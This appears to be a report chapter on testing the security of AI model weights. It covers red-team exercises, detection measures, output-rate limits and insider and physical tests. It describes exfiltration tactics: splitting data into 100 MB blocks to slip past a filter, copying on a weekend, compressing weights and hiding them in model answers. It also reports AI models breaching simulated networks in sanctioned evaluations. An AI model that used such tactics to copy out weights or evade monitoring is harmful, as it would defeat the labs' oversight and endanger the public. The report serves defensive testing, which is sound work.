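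The defenders had some success. After CISA's warning, they took the website off the public internet, though they left the server running, and a week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks, they reduced the red team's access to four machines. They discovered one break-in because someone was using a powerful key at odd times and for unusually long periods. But they missed the takeover of the Windows network, and the red team went unnoticed in an older part of the network that had no monitoring software. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would report what they saw but stop blocking it.

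Because CISA told the defenders where to look, the exercise can't show how long they would have taken to find the break-in unaided. CISA had good reason to warn them, since criminals could have used the same vulnerability. A lab would face the same choice between warning its defenders and keeping the test realistic if its testers found an open route to real weights.

In the second phase, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. A filter on outgoing web traffic probably stopped the first attempt, but the team succeeded when it sent the data in blocks of 100 megabytes. The organisation cut off the affected machine hours later. That was too late to stop the transfer, but an equally slow response might interrupt a theft of model weights, which are often more than a thousand times larger.

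In another test, the team created an account and gave it the highest administrative rights. The organisation had an alert for this, but it was off. Staff switched it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared. In a third test, the team ran fake ransomware on several employees' computers. Only two of nine users reported it, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

Some of the causes lay with management. The security staff had warned about the outdated software on the web server, and managers had accepted the risk. After an outside researcher broke in through the flaw, managers supported installing a protective filter, but staff set it only to watch traffic, not block it. The organisation had no working process for checking whether the repair had solved the problem.

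### A well-run organisation that noticed very little

In an earlier exercise, CISA's team spent three months in 2022 attacking a stronger target, a large, multi-site critical-infrastructure organisation that regularly tested its own defences and fixed the weaknesses it found (CISA 2023, advisory AA23-059A). The team searched more than three million internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it turned to the staff. The testers built a rapport with some employees by email and persuaded them to accept a fake meeting invitation. Two of the first seven people they approached gave them access.

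The team had two target servers and reached neither. It took over three workstations connected to them, but a multifactor authentication prompt stopped it at one server, and time ran out before it could try its plan for the other. The organisation never noticed any of this activity. It could truthfully have announced that the red team had failed to reach its targets, without disclosing that the team had moved across its sites undetected.

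Three of the 13 deliberately noisy actions drew a reaction. Defenders isolated one machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported fake ransomware. Nobody reacted when the team sent out a gigabyte of mock data.

Good defences slowed the team down in both exercises. In 2022, CISA couldn't crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it tried (service accounts belong to programs rather than people), and in the later exercise it failed on all 115. But it could get around the passwords by using keys and permissions that staff had left exposed. British banks have similar problems. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, a 2025 analysis of CBEST tests found that firms often failed to configure their systems securely.

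### Five measures of the result

Companies can use five main measures to describe what happened in an exercise:

- **Objective reached:** whether the team achieved the agreed goal, such as a complete copy of the dummy on an outside server.
- **Time to objective:** how long that took from the start of the attack or from first entry. The report should specify which.
- **Time to detection:** the time from first entry until a defender recognises an intrusion.
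- **Time to containment:** the time from detection until the team can no longer get closer to the target or take data out.
- **Share of actions detected:** the number of the team's logged actions that defenders recognised at the time, divided by the total.

Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends measuring the times to detection and containment, plus the time to eviction, which is how long defenders take to remove the attacker completely. It argues against counting the flaws a red team finds, because the count doesn't show whether a company is getting better at stopping attackers. For STAR-FS, another British testing scheme for financial firms, the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Capability Assessment Guide* (2024) has testers score detection and response as low, medium or high and add a written assessment.

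In protecting model weights, the order of events matters more than how long any one step takes. If a thief finishes copying a model on day 40 and the lab detects and blocks the thief on day 41, the weights are already stolen, even though containment came within a day of detection. A lab should therefore compare how long after entry the attacker was contained with how long after entry the attacker reached the objective.

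An average detection time can also mislead if it leaves out undetected intrusions. In 2023 a CISA red team spent five months inside a US federal agency, and the agency's security centre did not appear to investigate before the team revealed itself. A bug in one of the team's tools even sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, which the agency's tools did not flag as unusual. The correct entry for such a case is "not detected in five months".

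System administrators at the agency had spent weeks investigating some of the team's traffic, but the security centre knew nothing about it. A lab therefore needs to decide beforehand whose awareness counts as detection. It might also record both when an employee first became suspicious and when someone with the power to respond found out.

The share of actions detected depends heavily on which actions are counted. In CISA's 2022 exercise, the organisation reacted to three of 13 actions designed to attract attention, or 23%, and to none of the quieter actions that came before. A combined percentage would mostly reflect how many of each kind the team chose to carry out. Automatic reactions should also be counted separately from human ones, because antivirus software can delete a file without any defender realising an intruder put it there.

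After the exercise, defenders can learn more from the actions they missed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that they search their logs for every step of the attack and explain why their controls failed to catch it. If a step is in the logs, the company may only need a better alert, but if it left no trace, the company has to start collecting new data. The federal agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, which is shorter than a 16-week exercise, so a lab with such a policy would have to save its logs from the first day.

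### When the defenders catch the team early

If the defenders catch the team in the third week, the lab has evidence that its outer defences work but has not yet tested the inner ones. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) offers several ways to continue. The control team can explain the activity with a cover story, such as a small penetration test, or pause the attack until the defenders are less alert. The testers should then change their methods, since the ECB warns that teams often return with ones the defenders have already caught.

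As a last resort, the two sides can work together in what the ECB calls "catch-and-release". The defenders tell the testers what they have found, the testers confirm that it belongs to the exercise, and the defenders unblock the machine or account. The rest of the exercise still gives some evidence about detection, although the defenders now know to look, but it no longer tests whether they could have stopped the attack. The report should therefore record the catch as the result up to that date, and say that the testers reached anything later with the defenders' cooperation.

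### From disclosure to repair

The ECB gives the testers four weeks from the end of the attack to deliver their report. The defenders then write their own, in which they can dispute findings if they give reasons. In the joint replay, both sides also discuss what the testers could have done with more time and resources.

Defences can improve considerably when the red team and the defenders work together. After revealing itself at the federal agency, CISA spent three months working with the defenders. It withheld details such as file names and internet addresses so that they would learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour instead of searching for those details. They became faster at responding to known methods and uncovered activity they had missed. The agency later removed more than 30% of its Windows service accounts and rebuilt whole groups of servers.

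The ECB says testers should ideally wait until after the replay, which may be ten weeks away, to remove their tools and change stolen passwords. The delay preserves evidence, but it is a bad idea at a lab if it leaves a working route to the weights. The lab could instead save copies of the affected machines and close the route immediately. The web shell in CISA's exercise shows the risk of leaving an earlier tester's tools in place.

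The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires each finding to explain how the compromise happened and what its impact would have been without the limits of a test. Testers must support each finding with evidence such as logs or screenshots. They also estimate how skilled an attacker needed to be. If a team imitating a state finds that a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools could have done the same, the lab is vulnerable to many more attackers than the exercise set out to imitate.

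The report should separate these facts from the testers' advice. Russell and Jackson point out that advice is more open to bias when the assessor has a financial interest in it, as when a firm that sells monitoring software recommends more monitoring. Another expert can check whether an alert failed without agreeing with the testers about what the company should buy.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025), a bank names someone to carry out each repair and sets a date. It has to fix the underlying process as well as the individual fault, for example by updating a vulnerable server and improving how it updates servers in general. It may leave a flaw unfixed if it can justify accepting the risk. Accepting the risk is harder to defend at an AI company, because much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people who had no say in the decision.

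The ECB doesn't require the plan to include a retest. CISA's case shows why a lab should add one, since the organisation's managers could easily have believed that the new filter was protecting the web server. The retest should use both the original attack and a variation on it, in case the repair blocks only the exact steps in the report.

### A worked example at an AI lab

Marrowby AI, the invented company from the earlier scope example, claims to protect its strongest model at SL3. This account covers the first of Marrowby's three scenarios, in which ten testers imitate a crime group that starts with no access. The dummy model is an encrypted 1.2-terabyte file that Marrowby protects exactly as it protects the real weights. The exercise starts on a Monday.

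The testers spend days 1 to 14 on reconnaissance. They learn from job adverts and conference talks which cloud provider and research tools Marrowby uses, and they collect the names of 60 employees.

On day 15, the testers get in for the first time. One of them calls the help desk, pretends to be a salesperson who has lost a phone, and gets a new login. Two earlier calls failed because staff insisted on checking with a manager. The testers log all three calls so the report can show that the check works when staff follow it.

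**Day 30, wider access.** The team is stuck for two weeks at the barrier between the office network and the research cluster. It gets through with a login that a researcher had saved on a shared computer.

**Day 46, approach to the target.** In a shared folder, the team finds the key to an old service account, which can read and decrypt the dummy. The account can also read and decrypt the real weights, so the rules of engagement require the team to stop. The storage engineer on the control team removes the account's access to the real weights but not to the dummy, and the attack resumes on day 50.

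**Days 55 to 57, attempted removal.** At 6 a.m. on Saturday, the team starts copying the dummy to the outside server at 50 gigabytes an hour. An alert goes off at 8 a.m. The copy finishes at 6 a.m. on Sunday. An analyst opens the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday, recognises an intrusion and blocks the connection at 11 a.m. By day 60 the defenders have removed the team's last foothold.

The other two scenarios continue until day 112, when the control team tells the defenders about the exercise. The testers deliver their report in week 20, and the replay follows in week 25.

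| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reached: a complete copy of the dummy on the outside server |
| Time to objective | 41 days from first entry, including a four-day halt |
| Time to detection | 42 days from first entry; 51 hours after copying began |
| Time to containment | 2 hours from detection; 29 hours after the copy was complete |
| Time to eviction | 3 days from detection |
| Share of actions detected | 4 of 40, or 10%; another 22 appeared in logs, and 14 left no trace |

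Marrowby could accurately publicise a two-hour containment time, but by the time it contained the breach, the thief would have had the model for more than a day. If an analyst had read the alert at once and taken the same two hours to respond, the transfer would have stopped after 200 gigabytes, a sixth of the file. Weekend cover would therefore have made a large difference, but it would not have fixed the old account, which a more patient thief could have used to copy the file slowly enough to avoid the alert.

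After the retests, the two main findings in the report read as follows.

| | Finding 1: An old service account could decrypt the weights | Finding 2: Nobody read a transfer alert for 49 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Critical | Critical |
| Cause | A researcher created the account for a project that ended eight months earlier and left its key in a folder that 310 people could open. Marrowby has no process for removing access when a project ends. | The alert went to a mailbox that staff check only on weekdays. Marrowby had tested whether the alert worked, but not whether anyone responded. |
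| Effect on the weights | Anyone with the key could read and decrypt the strongest model. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to make full copies. | The team removed the whole dummy. Marrowby could not have recovered real weights taken in the same way. |
| Skill needed | Low once inside the research cluster; the team used no unknown software flaw. | Low; the team only had to start on a Saturday. |
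| Repair | Delete the account and change the encryption keys within a day. Within 30 days, give every service account an owner and an expiry date, and start weekly searches for exposed keys. The head of infrastructure is responsible. | Within 14 days, send the alert to an on-call analyst's phone and let that analyst cut outgoing connections without further approval. The head of security operations is responsible. |
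| Retest | In week 22 the old key no longer worked. The testers left five harmless keys in shared folders, and the weekly search found four. The finding stays open until a repeat test finds all five. | On a Sunday in week 22, the analyst answered within five minutes but lacked permission to cut the connection. Marrowby corrected this. On a Sunday in week 24, the analyst cut it 25 minutes after the alert, when about 120 gigabytes had left. The response is now adequate, but too much data can still leave before the alert goes off. |

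## Testing whether weights can be copied out

Marrowby's testers took 40 days to get from their first account to the start of copying, and one more day to copy the whole dummy. An exfiltration test covers only the copying. The testers start at the weight store, with the access an intruder would have if the earlier defences had failed, and try to get data out. This takes much less time than a full exercise, so a lab can repeat it often.

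### Attempts by software and by people

RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual tests of whether weights can be copied out. In the automated test, the lab puts a program inside the protected setup, where it continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Some people call this blue-dye testing. In the manual test, a team starts at the server that holds the weights, looks for unusual ways out and deals with any it finds.

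The program can run all day, so it should notice if an engineer opens a connection to fix a fault and forgets to close it. But it tries only the routes its programmers thought of. A person might notice that the store sends error reports to a supplier and wonder how much data would fit in an error report.

If the program finds no way out, either the network is sealed or the program has stopped working. To tell the difference, the lab can occasionally open a harmless route on purpose and check that the program reports it. In a weight enclave, where machines run only signed code, the lab needs two versions of the program. The unsigned version should fail to start, which tests the block on unapproved code but not the network. To test the network, the lab runs the signed version, which should start but reach nothing.

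A more general control in NIST's catalogue, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and test for it, but lets the organisation decide how often to test. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) includes this control without setting a frequency, so a lab could technically comply by testing once every five years. It would make more sense to run the automated test continuously and the manual one after every significant change to the network or the research tools.

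As in a full exercise, testers should use dummy data, and they should try to disguise some of it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a thief who controls a model's server but has to hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers because the defender inspects all outgoing data. Sending one enormous file would test whether the lab notices a sudden rise in traffic, but not whether it would notice this thief.

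### The arithmetic of a rate limit

A lab can't be sure that it has found every route out. With an output-rate limit, it accepts that some data will leave and restricts the amount. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) put it in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. The protection comes from the time a theft would take:

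time to steal = effective size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

The effective size is the smallest amount of data from which a thief could rebuild a useful model. Copying out all of Marrowby's 1.2 TB dummy took 24 hours at 50 GB an hour.

The table applies RAND's suggested limits to a 1 TB model, first for a thief who needs the whole file and then for one who needs only 100 GB.

| Limit | Data out per year | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
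|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: one account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 50 such accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 figures are all examples for one design, in which researchers may run any code on the weights but can take out only a little data. The figures are inconsistent. The 1% ceiling applies to everyone's combined output, but for a 1 TB model, a single researcher who used the full monthly quota for a year would exceed it, and 50 researchers would take out 60 times the limit. To stay under the ceiling, each of the 50 could take out only about 17 MB a month.

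RAND considered whether several researchers might use their whole quotas to steal weights, and argued that the time required would make the theft less feasible or less useful. That argument is reasonable if the thief needs the full terabyte, but much less so if 100 GB is enough. The thief would still need all 50 accounts to finish in two months, so testers should check whether one person can open extra accounts or use a colleague's quota.

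RAND also describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second, but it is 889 bits per second (400,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds). RAND probably meant bytes, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes per second. An engineer who followed the figure in bits would give researchers about a ninth of the intended allowance. If a lab wanted a limit of 100 bits per second but set it to 100 bytes, it would let out eight times too much data. An exfiltration test would reveal either mistake, because testers measure what arrives outside instead of relying on the settings.

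The SL4 limit of 5% covers more than the SL3 ceiling, although it looks looser. It applies to all network connections out of the protected setup combined, whereas the SL3 ceiling applies to one kind of research access. Hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, has to enforce the limit. For a 1 TB model, 5% a year is about 12,700 bits per second, less than a quarter of the speed of an old 56k dial-up modem. A thief who needed only 100 GB would still have it in two years, though by then the model might be well behind the best available. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

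At SL5, the cap of 50 GB a month covers everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including disks and paper. For a 1 TB model, that is 12 times the SL4 rate, so the cap alone gives weak protection. RAND's other rules require several people to review and approve anything taken out and limit each storage device to a hundredth of the full weights. The cap becomes stricter as models grow, since the cap's 600 GB a year is 5% of a 12 TB model.

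Testers can check an annual limit in a day by sending data through every permitted connection at once and counting what arrives. If the limit is 5% of a 1 TB model per year, the day's total should be no more than about 137 MB. They need to test the connections together because ten links could each stay within their own limits and still exceed the total. They should also try to raise the limit from inside. If software on the weight server enforces it, anyone who controls the server may be able to switch it off.

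Alerts are a poor substitute for a limit on outbound data. In Marrowby's last retest, an analyst cut the connection 25 minutes after the alert, but 120 GB had already left. Under a limit of 1% of the weights a year, copying out that much would have taken ten years.

### Why a thief may need only part of the file

RAND gives two reasons to assume that the effective size is smaller than the file. Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, so a thief could shrink a model stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which consist partly of sub-networks that each handle only some of the input. A quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB. RAND advises labs to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file, and preferably smaller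 still.

Engineers normally compress a model so that it runs efficiently, which limits how far they can go. A thief can compress it much more and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times.

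The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A leading conventional method did no better at the same size than guessing, which would score about 25%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

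Brown and colleagues say their method achieves 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss. The evidence supports the lower end better than the upper end, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A larger, 7-billion-weight model fell from 70.5% to 61.2% after only sevenfold compression, although it also had much less repair training. The highest figure, 160-fold, comes from a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but nobody tested the compressed model's abilities. Larger models seemed easier to compress, which would be bad for frontier labs, but a good score on general knowledge doesn't show that a model's hardest skills would survive compression.

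Brown and colleagues also extend the formula to a public service, where the thief collects data through fake customer accounts:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

T is the time in days, M the size of the model, and c the fraction of that size that remains after compression. E is the amount of data the service sends each user per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. They assume a 3.6 TB model, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to one tenth. The table uses the maximum values for N and s.

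| What the service sends each user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text a day | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

If the defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a text-only thief has a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83% chance with it. The calculation favours the thief because it keeps the daily chance of detection the same however active the thief is, and leaves out the risk that someone notices the compression running on the lab's servers. A lab can measure that risk by having testers run a job that needs similar computing power next to the weights and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

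Adding one image a day shortens the time needed to steal the weights more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the image and speech generators, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold its weights.

They also tried to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tried to remove it. A watermark can also only help trace a copy after the theft.

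Small models are the hardest to protect with a rate limit. If a lab sets a 5% limit for its 1 TB model and keeps a capable 20 GB model in the same store, an attacker could copy out the smaller model in under five months. RAND warned in 2024 that rate limits might become unworkable if much smaller models became dangerous.

### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work.

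Part of the disagreement may come from thinking about different systems. A public service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, the figures Brown and colleagues assume, has to send out about 3 TB a day. That is three times the size of a 1 TB model, so a limit of a few per cent a year could not apply to it. On a research cluster, most of the data can stay inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results there and sending out only summaries, or removing a model's written reasoning and sending only its answer. A powerful model could also send out a brief plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

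For public services, Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose compressing the legitimate output. Text is easier to compress than weights, so a lab could lower the limit without sending users less text. Their best lossless method reduced chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. In the example above, that would still leave roughly 300 GB a day.

A more radical proposal from Rinberg and colleagues puts the strongest model behind a very strict output limit and lets it answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside drafts an answer, asks ten questions about it and then revises it, so only ten bits leave the protected system. On harder tests, this solved between 7% and 38% of the problems that the weaker model had failed and the stronger one could solve. These figures overstate the stronger model's contribution, because it was given the correct answer before it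 replied. On most of the tests, the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Users would therefore lose much of the stronger model's benefit. The researchers also point out that an attacker could use the same methods to extract more information per bit.

Anthropic described the preliminary limits it introduced in 2025 as more unusual and experimental than its other new controls. It had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is some evidence that limits are useful. But Anthropic did not say what the limits were, and it expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". An outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take without knowing the rate, the systems it covers and the assumed effective size of the weights.

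### Testing each layer as if the others had fallen

A rate limit can serve as what RAND calls an independent security layer, a defence that should hold even if every other layer has failed completely. RAND's benchmarks call for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers will have more unknown flaws to exploit and more unexpected methods. Testers try each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

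Suppose an SL3 lab protects its weights with two layers, a restricted interface to the weights and a hardware limit on output. To test the interface, the lab gives testers an authorised account and assumes they could send out any amount of data. They succeed if they can read the weights. To test the limit, the lab gives them full control of the weight server, and they succeed if they can send out more data than the limit allows. If they break only the interface, the lab has failed because it now depends on a single layer, even though a real thief might still have needed years to take the model.

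The rule is strict because the benefit of several layers depends on their failing independently. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker, two independent layers both fail 1% of the time and all four of four layers fail 0.01% of the time. But if the attacker has a 2% chance of stealing an administrator's account that controls every layer, the overall risk can't fall below 2%, however many layers the lab adds. Testers should look for anything the layers share, such as an administrator, a supplier or a piece of software. Thiergart and colleagues reduce one such risk by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product is less likely to expose the data.

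Requiring every layer to pass also makes failure more likely at higher security levels, which require more layers. If each layer has a 90% chance of passing its test, a lab with two layers passes overall 81% of the time, but a lab with eight passes only 43% of the time, even though the lab with eight may well be much safer. A report should therefore give the result for each layer as well as the overall verdict. It should also explain what the lab counted as a layer, since RAND specifies how many are required but doesn't list them.

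### Insiders who can already reach the weights

Some employees need access to the weight store, so an insider test should start with the account of someone who has that access. Anthropic distinguishes basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Its ASL-3 standard covers only basic insiders. RAND's SL3 attacker class includes insiders with significant access, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fail an SL3 insider test.

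Under Anthropic's two-person rule, a second person must approve an employee's access to model weights. The employee must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the access expires automatically. Testers could check such a system by submitting a plausible but false reason from a real researcher's account, since the second person might approve every request without reading it even if the software works perfectly.

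Colleagues may also notice a dishonest employee before any software does. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND recommends that a lab's security team stage suspicious incidents to see whether staff report them. At SL4, it also recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity, though it says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct and there is better evidence that they deter it.

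These tests should cover contractors too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Nobody took weights, but the contractors had this access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

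If a lab keeps its weights on rented machines, the host's employees are potential insiders too. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that it is unlikely to have achieved this where those companies host its weights. This is an outsider's judgement, not a test result. To test it, a lab would need the host's permission to give testers the role of a data-centre technician.

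### Carrying the weights out of the building

A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB. A model of that size would take 20 years to copy out over the network under the limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Under the same benchmark, one or two people should not be able to reach the machines without further approval, and nobody may bring phones, laptops or storage devices near them.

Physical testers have to find out whether someone can get in and whether they can leave with data. A lab could ask an authorised employee to carry a dummy storage card past the guards on several days, and record how often the guards find it. The trial needs to include people the guards know well, because guards may search a familiar engineer less carefully than a visitor. Testers could also try to attach a harmless device to a machine and see how long it stays there. With monthly searches, as at SL3, the device could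 go unnoticed for weeks even if staff follow the schedule. At SL5, RAND suggests detailed equipment inspections about once a week.

Some disks leave the lab legitimately, because they have failed or because the lab is moving a model to another site. Testers can take a retired disk from the disposal pile and try to read it. They can also try to divert a disk of encrypted dummy data while it is being moved between sites. If the same courier carries the disk and the key, testers who get both can decrypt the data, and a thief could do the same with a real model. If they get only the disk, the encryption has worked, but the lab still has to find out how it lost the disk.

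## How far a result can be trusted and for how long

When testers reach their goal, the result is much easier to interpret than when they fail. This is true whether they spend four months attacking a lab or an afternoon trying to carry a memory card past its guards.

### What success and failure prove

When testers copy a dummy weight file to an outside server, they prove that a route to the weights existed from their starting point. The company can still dispute how likely a thief would be to find that route.

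A failed attack proves only that one team failed under one set of rules. The defences may be good, or the team may have run out of time, as CISA's red team did in 2022.

A weak red team is better at refuting a lab's security claim than at supporting it. If two outside testers reach the weights in three weeks, the lab can't be at SL3 or above, because stronger attackers could do whatever those two did. If they fail, the lab has some evidence that it can stop attackers like them, but almost none that it can stop a state.

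### How many failures would be enough

Suppose every attempt on a lab has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true chance of success were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

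| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

When a lab has stopped one red team, 95% is an upper bound on its chance of losing its weights to the next, not an estimate of that chance. One test is too few to rule out a chance that high.

A single failed attack could easily mislead, as results from the UK's AISI show. In April 2026, AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single run had a 70% chance of failing, and three runs would all fail about a third of the time.

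Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that total risk down to 5%, a lab would have to hold the chance per attempt to about 0.26%. Demonstrating this through testing alone would take about 1,170 consecutive exercises in which the red team failed. No lab could run that many four-month exercises, so part of the evidence for its security has to come from understanding why its defences work.

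### When attempts are not independent or comparable

Real tests rarely meet the formula's assumptions. If Marrowby hires the same firm ten times and the firm never examines chip firmware, the ten failures provide no evidence about firmware. If the rules of every test forbid bribery, the 26% bound doesn't apply to a thief who bribes. Marrowby also changes its systems between tests, so the ten attempts don't all have the same target.

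The 64% figure has similar problems. Suppose the 5% chance arises because one lab in 20 has a flaw that any competent attacker would find. Twenty attempts on a lab chosen at random would then still have only a 5% chance of producing a success, because they would all succeed or all fail. But an attacker who maps the network during a failed attempt has a better chance next time, unless the defenders noticed and are now more alert. The real risk could therefore be well below 64% or above it.

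Later AISI tests show how badly the formula can fail when the attackers are not comparable. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. More failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have lowered the bound further but would not have helped anyone predict its successors' results.

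### Different testers find different flaws

The choice of tester can decide the result even on the same network. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 AI models try to break into one live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the break-in (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). If the owner had tested the network with any one of the other 17, it would have passed. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between the models, so the ranking had depended heavily on the harness each model used.

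Human teams also differ in what they find, partly because some get more time. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees cybersecurity tests of US military networks and new weapons. In its 2016 results, DOT&E described teams that were allowed to attack certain commands' networks all year round. These teams found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed.

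A lab can estimate how much its testers miss by hiring two teams that work independently. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws in Marrowby's research cluster, the second finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the flaws the first team found, so its 10 are probably about a third of the total, which would then be 30. Together the teams found 18, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number left is probably higher than 12.

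### What Pentagon red teams found over several years

Few organisations have published red-team results for as long as the US Department of Defense. The table covers five fiscal years, which end in September. The 2014 and 2016 results come from DOT&E, the 2017 results from its *Cybersecurity*, the 2018 results from Nextgov's *Cyber red teams find DOD systems tougher to crack* (2019), and the 2019 results from DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*.

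| Year | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 15 assessments of military commands and services; 21 tests of new systems | Compliance with network security standards above 85%, but generally poor defence against red teams. At least one mission at high risk in every exercise assessed |
| 2016 | Exercises, year-round attacks and tests of new systems | Some networks had recently withstood attackers of limited skill for the first time. Teams imitating moderate attackers or weaker ones still routinely got in and stayed hidden |
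| 2017 | Exercises, and tests of 30 new systems | Defenders detected more attacks than in 2014, but almost every test found exploitable problems |
| 2018 | 50 assessments | Networks harder to break into, missions still at risk |
| 2019 | Nearly 40 assessments; more than 60 tests of new systems | A widening gap between the red teams' abilities and those of hostile states |

The table covers different networks each year, so it isn't a precise measure of progress, but the same problems recur. High compliance did not stop the red teams, since one weak password could be enough. In 2014, programme managers had worked on the flaws found in earlier tests, but testers found new ones, nearly all within reach of a novice or intermediate attacker. A lab that has fixed every flaw in its last report should expect the next red team to find more.

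In a 2014 exercise called Turbo Challenge, US Transportation Command quickly detected and stopped an intermediate-level attack, which DOT&E called one of the few times a command had done so. The command used ordinary measures: it enforced strong passwords, secured its outward-facing servers, checked its logs with scripts and had a working process for responding to incidents.

By 2017 DOT&E had noticed that successful defences occurred in small networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. In the Air Force's network of about 800,000 users, by contrast, red teams found it easy to hide. The pattern is encouraging for a lab that confines its weights to a small enclave, provided someone watches the enclave closely. DOT&E found in another report that red teams had difficulty where well-trained staff actively defended a network that didn't automatically trust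 its own users and machines.

Defenders also detected testers much more often when the testers had to bring in unauthorised tools than when they could use the administrators' own. If a lab hires a team that uses conspicuous tools, the test may make its monitoring look better than it is.

The military rules also limited the tests. In 2014, commanders mostly let the teams gain access and copy information out, and seldom let them disrupt anything. That made the exercises less realistic as preparation for war, but the limit matters less for a lab worried about theft, because a thief would gain access and copy data out.

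### Can anyone imitate a top state attacker?

If a lab's most dangerous adversary is a major intelligence service, passing a private red team's test may seem worthless. The Pentagon's experience supports this objection. Its red teams include one from the NSA, yet in 2019 its testing office, DOT&E, warned that tests without a fully representative attacker may leave network owners with "a false sense of confidence". In its 2023 results, DOT&E was still asking for more red-team resources to imitate advanced attackers, and a private firm would start with less ability to imitate them than the Pentagon's teams have.

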